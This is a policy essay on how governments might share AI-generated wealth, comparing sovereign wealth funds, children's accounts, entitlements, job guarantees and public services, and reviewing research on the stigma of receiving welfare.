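The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations and could start by paying out 5% a year. With a population of about 342 million, the sum is:

$7 trillion × 0.05 ÷ 342 million ≈ $1,020 per person per year

To pay everyone the $1,800 a month that Ruth and Colin receive, at the same 5%, the fund would need about $148 trillion, or 21 times as much.

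Even the $1,020 is uncertain. Under the bill, Congress may appropriate up to 5% of the fund's average market value each year, less running costs, but does not have to. No payout may require the fund to sell shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable (Roll Call). If the fund's shares paid dividends of 1.2% a year, roughly what large American companies have paid recently, the fund would receive $84 billion a year, or about $245 a person.

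The $7 trillion is also the price investors put on these companies under private control. The commission's directors would be free to put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit, so investors might pay less for the other half of the shares. Sanders's office says that if values fell, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. The government would pay nothing for the shares, so it would lose no money of its own, but if the companies lost half their value, the 5% payment would fall to about $510.

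The voluntary offers are much smaller. At the $850 billion valuation that Stan gives, 5% of OpenAI is worth $42.5 billion, and paying out 5% of that each year would give each person about $6. If every company covered by the Sanders bill gave 5% of its shares, the payment would be about $100 a person.

### Accounts in a child's own name

Trump Accounts are the only design in the table that is already law. Congress created them in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, and any child under 18 with a Social Security number can have one, though an adult has to open it. The Treasury puts $1,000 into the account of each American citizen born from 2025 to 2028. Since July 2026, families and others have been able to add up to $5,000 a year in total, including up to $2,500 from an employer. Charities and governments can give more to broad groups of children.

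The money must go into low-cost funds that track an index of mainly American companies. Nobody can normally withdraw any until the year the child turns 18. After that, the account follows most of the rules for an ordinary retirement account, so the holder pays income tax on the gains and usually a 10% penalty on money taken out before age 59½, with exceptions for uses such as college costs and a first home.

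The child owns the account and, once they are an adult, no official decides whether to pay out. This is much closer to Meade's idea of ownership than a Treasury trust fund is. But the accounts do little to equalise capital. If shares gain 7% a year, the Treasury's $1,000 grows to about $3,400 by age 18, while a family that also saves the full $5,000 each year will have more than $170,000 for its child. Adults receive nothing, so neither Ruth nor Colin would qualify. The accounts also mostly hold shares in companies that are not AI developers, which spreads the risk but dilutes any claim on AI profits.

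Private accounts could still lead to universal basic capital if the state gave everyone a much larger sum. Dario Amodei of Anthropic listed universal capital accounts as an option besides universal basic income (Roll Call).

### When the regulator is also a shareholder

A government that owns shares in AI companies gains when they prosper, so it may hesitate to regulate them. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises this conflict. Suppose officials want to delay the release of a dangerous model, and the delay would lower the value of the Sanders fund by 10%. Everyone's payment could then fall by about $100 a year, so both voters and the Treasury would have a reason to oppose the delay.

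The federal government already has this conflict of interest, because it loses tax revenue whenever a rule reduces companies' profits. An equal dividend paid from taxes on AI would create the same temptation to avoid such rules. But a half share would make that temptation much greater than today's corporate tax does. Share prices also fall as soon as investors expect lower profits, so voters would see the cost of a safety rule almost immediately.

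Another reply is that good rules can separate the government's role as shareholder from its role as regulator. Under the bill, commissioners may own no shares in AI companies, may not have worked for one in the previous two years and may not join one for five years afterwards. They must publish their votes every quarter, and the president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. These rules prevent commissioners from enriching themselves, but they do nothing about the government's own interest in a high payout. The ban on bailouts also covers only the fund's money, so Congress could still use other money to rescue a company and protect the public's shares.

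Sanders thinks ownership would make control stricter, because the public would gain "the ability to stand up and say no" (Roll Call). The commission would have to manage the fund to promote public safety, worker welfare and fair competition, and its directors could act on those goals even against a company's financial interests. This would make soft treatment of the companies less likely, but it would also give the government a great deal of power over the industry. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, warned that state ownership would merge government and companies and could lead to a system of social control (Bao Yilong, 2026, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn). Kyrylenko similarly objects that government stakes would concentrate power in Washington.

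The danger depends on the size of the stake. A 5% holding gives the government a financial interest in the companies but little power over them, so the main worry is soft regulation. With 50% and a board presence, the main worry is too much state control. Corneo's fund would largely avoid both problems because it would invest across the world's stock markets and depend little on any one company. Under full automation, though, the value of almost every large company would depend on AI.

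### Who controls a public stake

Under the Sanders bill, citizens would have no share certificates, no vote in the commission and nothing to sell. Congress would set the payment each year, as Alaska's legislature does. The commission would vote the shares, and the president would choose its members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four members could belong to the same party, though both leaders normally come from their chamber's majority party. The public would gain seats on company boards, but individuals could influence the payment and the use of those seats only by voting in elections, which is the same control they have over a dividend.

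Some designs would give citizens a little more. In the People's Policy Project's *Social Wealth Fund for America*, Matt Bruenig proposes that the government own a large pool of income-earning assets and spend the returns on social welfare. Each citizen would hold one non-transferable share of the fund, and citizens together could influence corporate boards (The Intercept). They could also track their share's value online, as private investors do, which Bruenig concedes is "partially a communications gimmick". Citizens would have to organise in large numbers to have any influence over a company.

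Individual title gives people more control over their own money than over the companies. The holder of a Trump Account can decide as an adult when to sell, but the managers of the index funds cast the shareholder votes. Under Roemer's proposal, citizens could not sell, but they could move their coupons from a mutual fund they distrusted to another. The Sanders bill would not offer that choice.

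## The case for an entitlement

If Congress paid nothing from the Sanders fund in a given year, a citizen could vote against the legislators responsible but could not sue, because she would have no legal right to a payment. Supporters of entitlements want people to be able to sue. If the law entitles Ruth to $1,800 a month from the state, an official who withholds it is breaking the law, and a judge can order payment. Her income doesn't depend on anyone's generosity or on a company's profits that year.

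Being owed the money also addresses part of Anderson's worry about pity. Someone collecting a debt is in a stronger position than someone asking for help, and there is no reason to send her a sympathetic letter about her lack of talent with the payment.

### Marshall's social rights

T. H. Marshall's *Citizenship and Social Class* (1950) divided citizenship into civil rights, such as free speech, property ownership and access to the courts; political rights to vote and hold office; and social rights. Social rights range from "a modicum of economic welfare and security" to a full share in the way of life that a society regards as civilised. Marshall held that a person's entitlement to social rights does not depend on the person's economic value, a principle that transformative AI would severely test.

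Marshall used the English Poor Law of 1834 as his example of help without citizenship. Paupers who accepted relief got food and shelter but gave up their standing, because they surrendered their freedom by entering a workhouse and lost any right to vote. Marshall noted that Parliament did not lift this voting ban until 1918.

T. H. Marshall admired the new British welfare state mainly because it treated the whole population as one class. Rich and poor alike had insurance cards and collected children's allowances at the post office. He admitted that free health care could widen gaps in disposable income, since middle-class families who used to pay their doctors could spend that money on other things. He accepted the trade-off because "equality of status is more important than equality of income".

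### Citizenship, need and past contributions

A legislature can base a legal claim on citizenship, need or past contributions, and its choice determines what people must prove.

| Ground | What the claimant must prove | Example | What happens when few people have wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Membership of the country, or long residence | Free schooling | Everyone still qualifies, but the state needs another source of money |
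| Need | Low income and often low savings | American food stamps | Most people qualify, and officials still have to check |
| Past contributions | A record of paying in | US Social Security pensions | Older people keep their claims, and young people cannot build any |

Ruth's payment in the invented example is also an entitlement if the law requires the benefits office to pay everyone who passes the poverty test. She could then challenge a refusal, but she would still have to show an official her bank statements. A legal right alone therefore does not spare people the shameful revelation that worried Wolff. Whether they are spared depends on why they are entitled to the money, and American politicians have found entitlements based on contributions the hardest to attack.

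### Why Roosevelt made workers pay

American employees and their employers each pay 6.2% of wages into Social Security, up to a yearly limit. About ten years of such work earns a person a retirement pension, which the government calculates from her 35 best-paid years. She can claim it without telling officials what she has saved or who lives with her.

In 1941 Luther Gulick, an expert on public administration, suggested to President Franklin Roosevelt that levying payroll taxes for Social Security in the 1930s had been a mistake. *Luther Gulick Memorandum*, published by historians at the Social Security Administration, reproduces Gulick's note of the conversation. Roosevelt conceded that Gulick was probably right about the economics, but said that the taxes gave contributors a "legal, moral, and political right" to their pensions and unemployment benefits. Because of the taxes, he said, "no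 damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". He also thought that paying in would destroy the "relief attitude".

The financial link between what people pay in and what they draw out is much weaker than most contributors think. The first generation of pensioners received far more on average than they had paid, and later generations will probably pay far more than they receive (Financial History, 2025). The tax works mainly as a political promise. People who have paid it from their wages for 40 years believe they have bought their pensions, and a legislator who wants to cut those pensions has to tell them otherwise. Pensioners also tend to feel less shame than people on means-tested programmes, and many vote with their pensions in mind.

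### What the courts will protect

Roosevelt was right about the politics, but the Supreme Court later decided that the legal right was weaker than he had suggested. Ephram Nestor immigrated from Bulgaria in 1913 and paid Social Security taxes from 1936 to 1955. The government deported him in 1956 because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and it stopped his pension under a law Congress passed in 1954, when he had almost finished paying in. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Court ruled against him five to four. The majority held that contributors have no accrued property right in their benefits, because Congress needs to be able to adjust the system as conditions change. Congress still may not cut people off for wholly arbitrary reasons, but it otherwise has a great deal of freedom.

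According to History Cooperative, the case led the Yale law professor Charles Reich to write *The New Property* (1964), in which he called it the most important court decision on "government largess". By this he meant everything of value that the state hands out, including welfare payments, licences and contracts. More and more people depended on these for a living, yet officials could withdraw them far more easily than they could take someone's house. Reich described investigators who arrived at a mother's home at three in the morning to look for a man whose presence might end her payments. A family that feared losing its income was unlikely to insist on a warrant. He wanted courts to protect these benefits much as they protected private property.

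He won part of what he wanted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New Yorkers on welfare had sued over how the authorities ended their aid. The Court ruled five to three that welfare is a statutory entitlement, so the state must hold a hearing before it cuts anyone off (Constitutional Law Reporter). If the benefits office decides that Ruth's brother has moved in and is supporting her, it must give her its reasons, let her dispute the evidence before an impartial person, and keep paying her in the meantime.

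Judges will enforce the rules legislators have made, but the ruling does not help Ruth if legislators halve everybody's payment. Two weeks after *Goldberg*, in *Dandridge v. Williams*, the Court upheld a Maryland cap on monthly aid that applied regardless of family size. The legal scholar Jon Michaels writes that the Court entertained the idea of a constitutional right to welfare and then firmly rejected it.

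According to *A New New Property*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, even the procedural rights have done little for people on low incomes. A hearing is of limited use to someone who can't afford a lawyer or doesn't know she can ask for one. In 1976 the Court allowed the government to stop Social Security disability payments before a full hearing, partly because the people receiving them are not necessarily poor. Contributors thus have more political protection than welfare recipients but a weaker right to a hearing before their payments stop.

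Some critics think the courts have already gone too far in treating benefits as property. Law & Liberty's *Brennan's Best or the Court's Worst?* objects that *Goldberg* blurs an essential distinction between private property and government benefits. The distinction matters because benefits, unlike a house, commit taxpayers to future payments. Treating benefits as untouchable property would also make them harder to redesign, and a country where machines were replacing paid work would need to redesign many of them. But a legislature can lawfully end a benefit for bad reasons as well as good ones, which leaves people who live entirely on it insecure.

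### Benefits that start when jobs disappear

Some proposals would write future payments into law before anyone knows whether they will be needed. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who was running for Congress, announced an "AI dividend" in April 2026. A campaign memo described it as a direct payment programme that starts "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers" (Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*, 2026).

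In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores's plan would take effect after a lasting fall in the share of adults who work or look for work, a squeeze on wages in affected industries, or a rapid rise in productivity from AI without matching job growth. It would fund direct payments, training and education, and oversight of AI. The money would come from a tax on commercial AI use, from cutting tax breaks for AI investment that replaces workers, and from government warrants in AI companies, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Bores would set that price so high that the warrants pay off only if the companies succeed spectacularly, which is also when he expects people to need the money most.

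The plan is called a dividend but designed like insurance. Bores himself compares it to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down. Yet he also argues that AI wealth is "built off our data, our ideas, our work", which is the inheritance argument for an equal dividend. By that argument, everyone would be entitled to a share if AI companies grew rich while employment held up, but under the plan's triggers they could get nothing. Because the payments are called a dividend, people might also feel cheated if they stopped when employment recovered.

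Bores's proposal is also an unusual kind of insurance, because its triggers depend on the whole economy. A fire policy pays the person whose house burned down, but a bookkeeper who lost her job early would have to wait until enough other people had lost theirs.

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes that the government first make sure unemployment insurance, food stamps and Social Security can handle large numbers of claims. The government would then specify extra cash support, training and wage insurance that expand automatically once disruption from AI passes set thresholds, which *OpenAI Unveils New Deal Blueprint for Superintelligence* calls "tripwires". Wage insurance makes up part of the difference in pay when someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one.

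An automatic trigger gives people a firmer claim than a promise to act later, because the government has to pay once the numbers reach the threshold. The U.S. Senate's *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), a bill on extended unemployment benefits, includes a trigger that goes on when the national unemployment rate, averaged over three months, is at least half a percentage point above its earlier low.

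Legislators would have to choose the statistic carefully, because official unemployment figures count only people who are looking for work. In a group of 1,000 adults, if 601 have jobs and 25 are looking for one, the unemployment rate is 4%. If AI replaced 76 of the workers and they all stopped looking for work, the rate would rise only to about 4.5%, even though one job in eight had disappeared. Bores's plan would probably cover this case, because falling labor force participation is one of its triggers.

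Ioana Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* proposes combining two programmes. Workers displaced by AI would get longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance for a limited time. Everyone would also get a small cash payment, funded by a tax on the digital sector. The government could increase this payment if jobs became scarce across the economy. For the first programme, officials would still have to decide whether AI caused a worker's job loss, and even her employer may not know.

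### Public jobs paid for by a tax on tokens

Some politicians would rather guarantee work than income. On 6 August 2026 Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). To fund jobs, it would tax large AI companies on the tokens they sell (the small units of text that AI models process) or on their AI revenue, whichever brings in more. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the rates as 2% on tokens and 3% on revenue while unemployment is 5% or less. The rates would rise with unemployment, so the jobs programme could expand as payroll tax revenue fell.

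The money would fund a Work Protection Administration, modelled on the New Deal agency that employed millions of people in the 1930s. It would pay for jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). Casar argues that most Americans want the chance to work hard at jobs worth doing. He has some support abroad. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, 52% of 1,041 people surveyed in 64 countries preferred a society of guaranteed jobs, while 39% preferred one of guaranteed income.

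However, the bill would not guarantee anyone a job. The grants would go to states, cities, unions, nonprofits and similar bodies, and jobseekers could apply to them but could not demand to be hired. The scheme would also be small at the starting rates. If the companies earned $200 billion a year from AI, a 3% tax would raise $6 billion, enough for about 100,000 jobs at $60,000 each. In the example of the 1,000 adults, the rates would not rise, because unemployment would still be below 5%.

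### Free public services

A government could also provide health care, education, transport or housing free to everyone. Marshall admired this kind of entitlement most, because it can change how people live together as well as what they can afford. If the public service is good enough for nearly everyone to use, the extras that rich people buy become "frills and luxuries", and using the service, like collecting an equal dividend, reveals nothing about a person's income.

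Services were also popular in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey. Asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% of participants chose free public services and only 10% chose cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% wanted cash sent straight to people and 9% preferred government grants or better services. The organisation suspects that people want the services but don't trust governments to run them, and 56% said they distrust their government. Participants were internet users recruited through a survey platform, and two thirds were under 35, so the figures are only a rough guide to world opinion.

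People who receive services also have less say over how they live than people who receive cash. Ruth can't pay her heating bill with a free bus pass. A right to a service is also hard to enforce, as Marshall pointed out. A court can order a school to admit a child, but it can't easily order good teaching. He thought that citizens' "legitimate expectations" matter most here, and that Parliament or the local council should provide the remedy when those expectations aren't met. Someone with a right to $1,800 a month can at least prove that a payment of $1,500 is too little.

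### Earning a claim without a wage

The contributory model has a serious problem in an economy run by machines, because wages both fund the pensions and determine who has a right to them. If taxable wages fell by half, payroll tax revenue would fall by half while the number of pensioners stayed the same. Ruth and Colin would have earned pension rights as bookkeepers, but a 20-year-old who never found a job would have none. The country could end up divided between an older generation with earned rights and a younger one that has to ask for help.

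Replacing the money is easier than keeping Roosevelt's protection against politicians. OpenAI's proposals would shift taxes from labour towards capital, corporate income and possibly automated labour (eWeek's *OpenAI Warns AI Could Hit Jobs, Taxes, and Society All at Once*). But if companies paid all the tax, recipients could no longer say that the money came out of their own wages, and that protection would be weaker.

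The state could instead count unpaid activities as contributions. Britain already gives credits towards the state pension to parents who claim child benefit for a child under 12. Germany's pension system treats a parent as having earned roughly the average wage for three years for each child born since 1992. OpenAI suggests direct support that recognises caregiving as valuable work, and a government could credit study in the same way. Social Security has never matched benefits closely to payments, so these credits would loosen the principle that benefits are earned through contributions without abandoning it.

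Credits would let people still feel they had earned the money, but officials would have to decide what counts. Birth records make a parent's claim easy to check, but caring for a neighbour or studying at home is much harder to verify. If the state accepted everyone's word, the credits would soon mean little. If it checked, Ruth might have to bring the benefits office a diary of her mother's care instead of her bank statements. People who had nobody to look after, or were too ill to study, would have to prove that they deserved an exemption.

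Basing the claim on citizenship would avoid these checks but cost much more. On Nayebi's figures, paying every American adult $1,800 a month would cost about a fifth of GDP. A claim based on citizenship would also remove the idea of giving something in return, which many voters care about. Marshall made social rights conditional on the general duties of citizenship and considered the duty to work the most important of them. A state could hardly enforce that duty if employers had no use for most people's labour.

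A strict citizenship rule would also exclude immigrants who had not become citizens, however long they had lived and worked in the country. Nestor paid in for 19 years without becoming a citizen, so under such a rule he would never have qualified for the pension that Congress took away.

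## What makes receiving money shameful

Supporters of all three models want to spare people the shame that Ruth might feel at the benefits office, but their proposals assume different causes of that shame. She may be ashamed because she has to prove that she is poor, because she gets cash without earning it, or because her neighbours despise the other people on her programme and count her among them. She may also be ashamed of needing help at all, in which case no design would fully spare her.

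An equal dividend would remove the test, and Ruth would receive the same payment as everyone else, but the money would still be unearned. An ownership stake or a contributory pension gives people a reason for the payment that is similar to having earned it. Which model best protects standing therefore depends on which cause of shame matters most. Most of the evidence comes from programmes for people on low incomes, so it applies only indirectly to a payment to everyone.

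### Shame as a cost of claiming

In 1983 the American economist Robert Moffitt built shame into an economic model to explain why many people do not claim benefits they qualify for. In its simplest form, a person with income Y claims a benefit B when

U(Y + B) − U(Y) > φ

U is a person's wellbeing at a given income, and φ (phi) is the wellbeing a person loses to the stigma of being on welfare. Economists often let U be the natural logarithm of income, because an extra dollar helps a poor person more than a rich one. Suppose the benefit is $1,000 a year and φ is 0.1. Someone with an income of $6,000 would gain ln(7,000) − ln(6,000) = 0.154, which is more than φ, so she would claim the benefit. Someone with $12,000 would gain only 0.080 and would not claim it. With these numbers, people claim if their income is below about $9,500.

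Two people can feel the same shame about claiming a benefit, and one may still claim it because she needs the money more. Claiming a benefit therefore does not prove that a person feels no shame about it.

Manchester and Mumford (2008) explain in *How Costly is Welfare Stigma?* that Moffitt tested for two forms of stigma cost, a flat one, as in the formula, and one that grows with the benefit because people value a dollar of welfare less than a dollar from another source. Using data on single women and the main American cash welfare programme of the time, he found evidence only of a flat cost. A large enough payment outweighs a flat cost. In the example, raising the benefit to $1,300 would persuade the person with $12,000 to claim.

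A payment that replaced wages would easily outweigh the stigma of claiming it. At $1,800 a month, the person with $12,000 would gain 1.03, about ten times the stigma (φ = 0.1), and someone with no other income would have little choice but to claim. That person would still feel the stigma, which would be as bad as losing about $2,060 of their $21,600 a year. So if nearly everyone claimed an AI payment, that would be poor evidence that nobody felt ashamed of it.

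Moffitt's φ also combines shame with the trouble of filling in forms and visiting offices. Manchester and Mumford separated the two for American single mothers, using survey data from the 1990s on food stamps and on WIC, which provides food for mothers and young children. They assumed that each programme takes up its own time, but that the shame of being on welfare is the same whether a woman uses one programme or both. They estimated that food stamps took about 0.8 hours a week and WIC about 1.3. They valued that time at about $9 a week for the women who took part, and put the average psychological cost at about $215 a week.

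The $215 estimate depends heavily on the assumption. If a woman has to learn only once how the welfare office works, for example, the method counts that effort as shame. But even a much smaller estimate would exceed the time cost, so simpler forms alone would probably not remove most of what deters people.

Some economists argue that stigma is useful because it discourages people who could manage without help and leaves benefits to those who need them most. Manchester and Mumford found little support for this. Women who cared more about leisure tended to feel a lighter psychological burden, so shame was a stronger deterrent for women who were keener to work. The burden also rose with education. If that pattern held after automation, former bookkeepers like Ruth and Colin might feel more shame than people with less schooling.

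### Four kinds of stigma

The psychological cost in these models is whatever money and time leave unexplained. In *Stigma and the Social Safety Net*, Lasky-Fink, Linos and Wallace (2026) asked people about stigma directly, in four studies with 11,164 Americans between August 2024 and May 2025. In the first two, they used people's answers to narrow 49 statements about benefits to 15, which fall into four groups.

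| Kind of stigma | What it measures | One of the statements, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Contempt for people who receive the benefit | Most recipients are poor because of their own choices |
| Internalised | Shame about receiving it oneself | I would think less of myself |
| General anticipated | Contempt expected from other people | Others would look down on me if they knew |
| Anticipated treatment | Bad treatment expected when applying for or using it | I would not get respectful treatment when I applied |

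People reported less societal stigma than any other kind. They may have judged themselves more harshly than they judged others, but they may also have hidden any contempt for others from the researchers.

The third study had 4,376 participants, including extra people on low incomes. Each read a short description of one programme, chosen at random from six means-tested programmes and Social Security. Stigma was 0.31 to 0.74 standard deviations (SD) higher for the means-tested programmes than for Social Security. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.74 SD means about 77% of people who read about Social Security rated it as less stigmatising than the average for the means-tested programmes.

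Participants were randomly assigned a programme to read about, so differences between the participants are unlikely to explain the gap. But the programmes differ in several ways that could. Social Security has no means test, its recipients are mostly old, and they or their families have usually paid in. Wolff would attribute the gap to the lack of a shameful test and Roosevelt would attribute it to the contributions, and we cannot tell from this comparison which of them is right.

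The means test cannot fully explain the stigma, because stigma also varied among means-tested programmes. Internalised stigma was 0.47 SD higher for Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), the main cash welfare programme for families, than for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. That difference is larger than the 0.42 SD gap in internalised stigma between conservatives and liberals.

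College graduates looked down on recipients 0.15 SD less than other people did, but expected to feel 0.11 SD more ashamed if they became recipients themselves. The difference in expected shame is small, but it matches Manchester and Mumford's finding that the psychological burden rises with education. People receiving government assistance reported less stigma of both kinds. Experience of benefits may reduce shame, or people who feel little shame may be more likely to apply.

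### Shame and the willingness to apply

Lasky-Fink and colleagues also asked participants whether they would apply for the programme they had read about. Among people on low incomes, willingness to apply was 18.8 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in internalised stigma, the shame they expected to feel themselves. If 65 in 100 people with average shame would apply, only about 46 in 100 would apply at one standard deviation above average. The difference was 12.3 points for societal stigma, their opinion of other recipients, so their own expected shame was the better predictor.

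These figures are correlations, because the researchers could not randomly assign people to feel more or less ashamed. The analysis controlled for income, race, political ideology, trust in government and other factors, but someone with another reason for never applying might still attribute her decision to pride. Participants were also describing what they would do, and a person who cannot pay the rent may apply despite her pride. Lasky-Fink and colleagues say that further studies are needed to establish how much of the relationship is causal.

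Each extra SD of societal stigma was also associated with 0.40 SD more tolerance for burdens on recipients, such as work requirements and demands for documents, and with 0.27 to 0.35 SD less support for spending on programmes for the poor. The relationship was about equally strong among liberals and conservatives, although liberals were much more generous on average. Voters who look down on recipients are more likely to support checks like those Ruth goes through every spring. Contempt for recipients of an AI payment could therefore lead to harsher rules and a smaller budget, even if everyone who qualified was willing to claim.

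### Random comparisons of programme designs

In the fourth study, Lasky-Fink and colleagues showed 4,000 people four pairs of invented programmes that varied in ten ways, including the kind of help, its duration, the income limit and the sort of people who received it. For each pair, participants chose the programme they would be more ashamed to join, or said there was no difference. They answered similar questions about the other three kinds of stigma. The researchers assigned each programme's features at random so that they could estimate each feature's separate effect.

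The table shows the results for the features that matter most for a dividend. A one-point difference means that one more person in 100 chose the programme as the more stigmatised.

| Feature | Compared with | Effect on stigma |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted cash | Help in kind | 1.9 points more shame |
| Unrestricted cash | Cash for certain purposes only | 1.3 points more shame |
| Payments for up to five years | Payments for up to six months | More shame, by about as much as for unrestricted cash |
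| Light paperwork and other requirements | Heavy requirements | 3.7 points more shame among conservatives, 3.2 points less among liberals |
| Income limit of $10,000 for a family of three | Income limit of $58,000 | 3.9 to 4.9 points more, depending on the kind of stigma |

Narrow eligibility raised stigma more than any other factor in the table. Participants also attached more stigma to programmes that served larger shares of women, immigrants, Black people and unemployed people. Both liberals and conservatives did so, though the effects were larger among conservatives.

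Simpler paperwork increases stigma among conservatives, who may feel that a strict check proves that a recipient deserves the money. Liberals would be more ashamed to join a programme with heavy requirements, which is consistent with Wolff's argument about shameful revelation. Lasky-Fink and colleagues say in their summary that simpler access increases stigma, but this doesn't hold for both groups. A government that wants to protect everyone's standing would have to deal with both reactions.

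The two studies seem to disagree about housing. In the later one, participants attached less stigma to invented programmes that helped with housing than to those that helped with general expenses. In the earlier one, the real rental assistance programme was one of the two most stigmatised. Part of the difference probably comes from the reputation of the real programme and its tenants, which an invented programme lacks. A new AI payment would also start without such a reputation, but it could acquire one, especially if at first it went only to people who had lost their jobs.

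### What the conflict means for an AI dividend

An equal dividend would be unrestricted cash, paid for life with little paperwork. In the random comparisons, unrestricted cash and long duration make a programme more shameful for the average person, and light paperwork makes it more shameful for conservatives. The dividend would also be open to everyone, which should make it less shameful. But added together, unrestricted cash and long duration raise shame by about four points compared with brief help in kind, which would cancel most or all of the reduction from raising the income limit.

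Simple addition goes well beyond the evidence, however, because the experiment did not include a universal programme. Lasky-Fink and colleagues report only two income limits, and even the higher one, $58,000 for a family of three, would exclude many ordinary families. The plan for a related Harvard experiment on benefit fraud, *What Shapes Perceptions of Fraud in the Social Safety Net?*, uses the same two income levels, and its easiest option automatically pays only those who are eligible. Going from a generous limit to no limit could have a much larger effect than raising a low limit, because a universal payment no longer identifies anyone as poor.

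Whether cash would still be shameful in a universal programme depends on why it is shameful now. One explanation is that many people believe the poor waste money, which is one of the 15 statements in the stigma scale. A grocery voucher protects its holder from that suspicion. If surgeons and bookkeepers received the same cash, the suspicion would not fall on any particular group. Another explanation is that people feel ashamed of taking any money they have not earned, however many others take it. In that case, an equal dividend would spread the shame to more people.

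Social Security is some evidence for the first explanation. It gives pensioners unrestricted cash for life, yet participants attached much less stigma to it than to means-tested programmes, some of which provide help in kind. So long-term cash is not always more shameful than other help. But pensioners have also paid the contributions that Roosevelt relied on. An equal dividend would have neither a means test nor a record of contributions, and neither Harvard experiment includes that combination.

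Neither experiment included an ownership stake. The idea that Colin would feel no shame about income from his fund is based on how people treat shareholders today, most of whom bought or inherited their shares. If a government gave everyone shares, people might see them as property or as welfare.

### When more of the neighbours claim

*Understanding welfare stigma* (Besley and Coate, 1992) offers two theories of why people look down on welfare recipients. The first is statistical discrimination, in which people know little about a recipient except that she gets a benefit, so they assume she has the faults they think typical of recipients. The second is taxpayer resentment, in which people are angry because they are paying for her. If everyone received a dividend, statistical discrimination should disappear, but resentment could remain as long as some people worked and paid tax while others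 lived on the payment.

Celhay, Meyer and Mittag (2025), in *Stigma in Welfare Programs*, found evidence that fits the first theory. They studied whether recipients admitted to receiving benefits, because people who don't claim may be ashamed, unaware of the programme or put off by the paperwork, and these reasons are hard to separate. Recipients have already got past the last two obstacles. They also lose nothing by hiding the benefits in a survey, so even mild shame might show in their answers.

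The three economists matched surveys of households in New York State with the state's payment records. In the larger survey, about a quarter of households on food stamps and 59% of those on cash welfare did not report the benefit. The economists also compared neighbourhoods of about 4,000 people. Where the share of households on food stamps was 10 percentage points higher, the share of recipients who did not report them was 0.9 points lower, after allowing for income and other characteristics. The difference was 3.2 points for cash welfare, but that estimate is less certain because far fewer households received cash welfare.

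Poorer neighbourhoods might differ in some other way that makes people report more accurately, so Celhay and colleagues ran several checks. They used distance to the nearest welfare office, which affects how many neighbours claim but should not affect how honestly a recipient answers a survey, and again found that recipients were more likely to report their food stamps where more neighbours claimed. They also compared postal answers with interviews. In interviews, under-reporting of food stamps fell by about 1.25 points for every 10-point rise in local participation, while in postal answers the fall was close to zero. This is consistent with people hiding something embarrassing from a stranger, though the households that needed an interviewer also differed somewhat from those that replied by post.

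The effect is real but small. On average, about 30% of households in a recipient's neighbourhood received food stamps. If the relationship stayed linear until every household received them, the share of recipients who failed to report them would fall by about six points, from 25% to 19%. Much of the failure to report probably has other causes, such as forgetting. The relationship may also not stay linear, because people have nothing to hide where everyone is a recipient. Celhay and colleagues had no data on such a neighbourhood, and both programmes they studied are means-tested.

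The finding does matter for the mixed period, when AI has replaced some workers and not others. If the government paid only people who had lost their work, the first to claim would find it hardest to admit, and it would become easier once many of their neighbours were claiming too. An equal dividend would avoid this because everyone would start receiving it at the same time.

### A town where everyone was eligible

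In the 1970s, the Canadian government and the province of Manitoba tested a guaranteed income in an experiment called Mincome. In most such experiments, researchers pick scattered households at random, so a recipient's neighbours are not eligible. Mincome did this in some places, but in Dauphin, a town of about 9,000 people, every resident could join for three years.

Mincome was not a universal basic income, because the payment depended on a household's income. Calnitsky and Latner, in *Basic Income in a Small Town*, give the amounts in 2014 Canadian dollars. For a family of four, the payment was:

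payment = $19,500 − 0.5 × earnings

A family with no earnings received $19,500, and one that earned $6,000 received $16,500. The payment fell to zero at earnings of $39,000, close to the town's median household income. About 18% to 20% of residents received money at some point.

The sociologist David Calnitsky studied how recipients felt about Mincome, Manitoba's guaranteed income experiment. The organisers had run short of money and closed the project in 1979 without an official report, leaving the completed surveys in an archive. *More Normal than Welfare* (Calnitsky, 2016) compares the answers that 407 heads of household in Dauphin gave in August 1976 with those of 40 people on ordinary welfare elsewhere in Manitoba and 98 people from small towns who received neither Mincome nor welfare.

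Among Mincome participants, 92% said they never felt embarrassed around people who were not on their programme, compared with 65% of welfare recipients. Welfare recipients were also twice as likely to have tried to hide their payments from workmates, friends or shops. Only 6% of Mincome participants said they would go on welfare if it would raise their income, while 70% of welfare recipients would have joined Mincome. One man refused to consider welfare, writing "I'll suffer instead", but joined Mincome because he needed extra money.

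Calnitsky attributes the difference to three features of Mincome. First, it applied the same rules to low-paid workers, unemployed people and former welfare recipients, so joining did not put a person in a despised group. Second, it calculated payments by formula from an income report that people posted each month, whereas people on welfare usually collected their money in person, and officials could visit their homes unannounced and use their own judgement about who qualified. Third, the government presented Mincome as research that would benefit all Canadians. Among participants' reasons for joining, 44% mentioned money, but 12% were about helping with the research and 8% were that someone had asked them to join.

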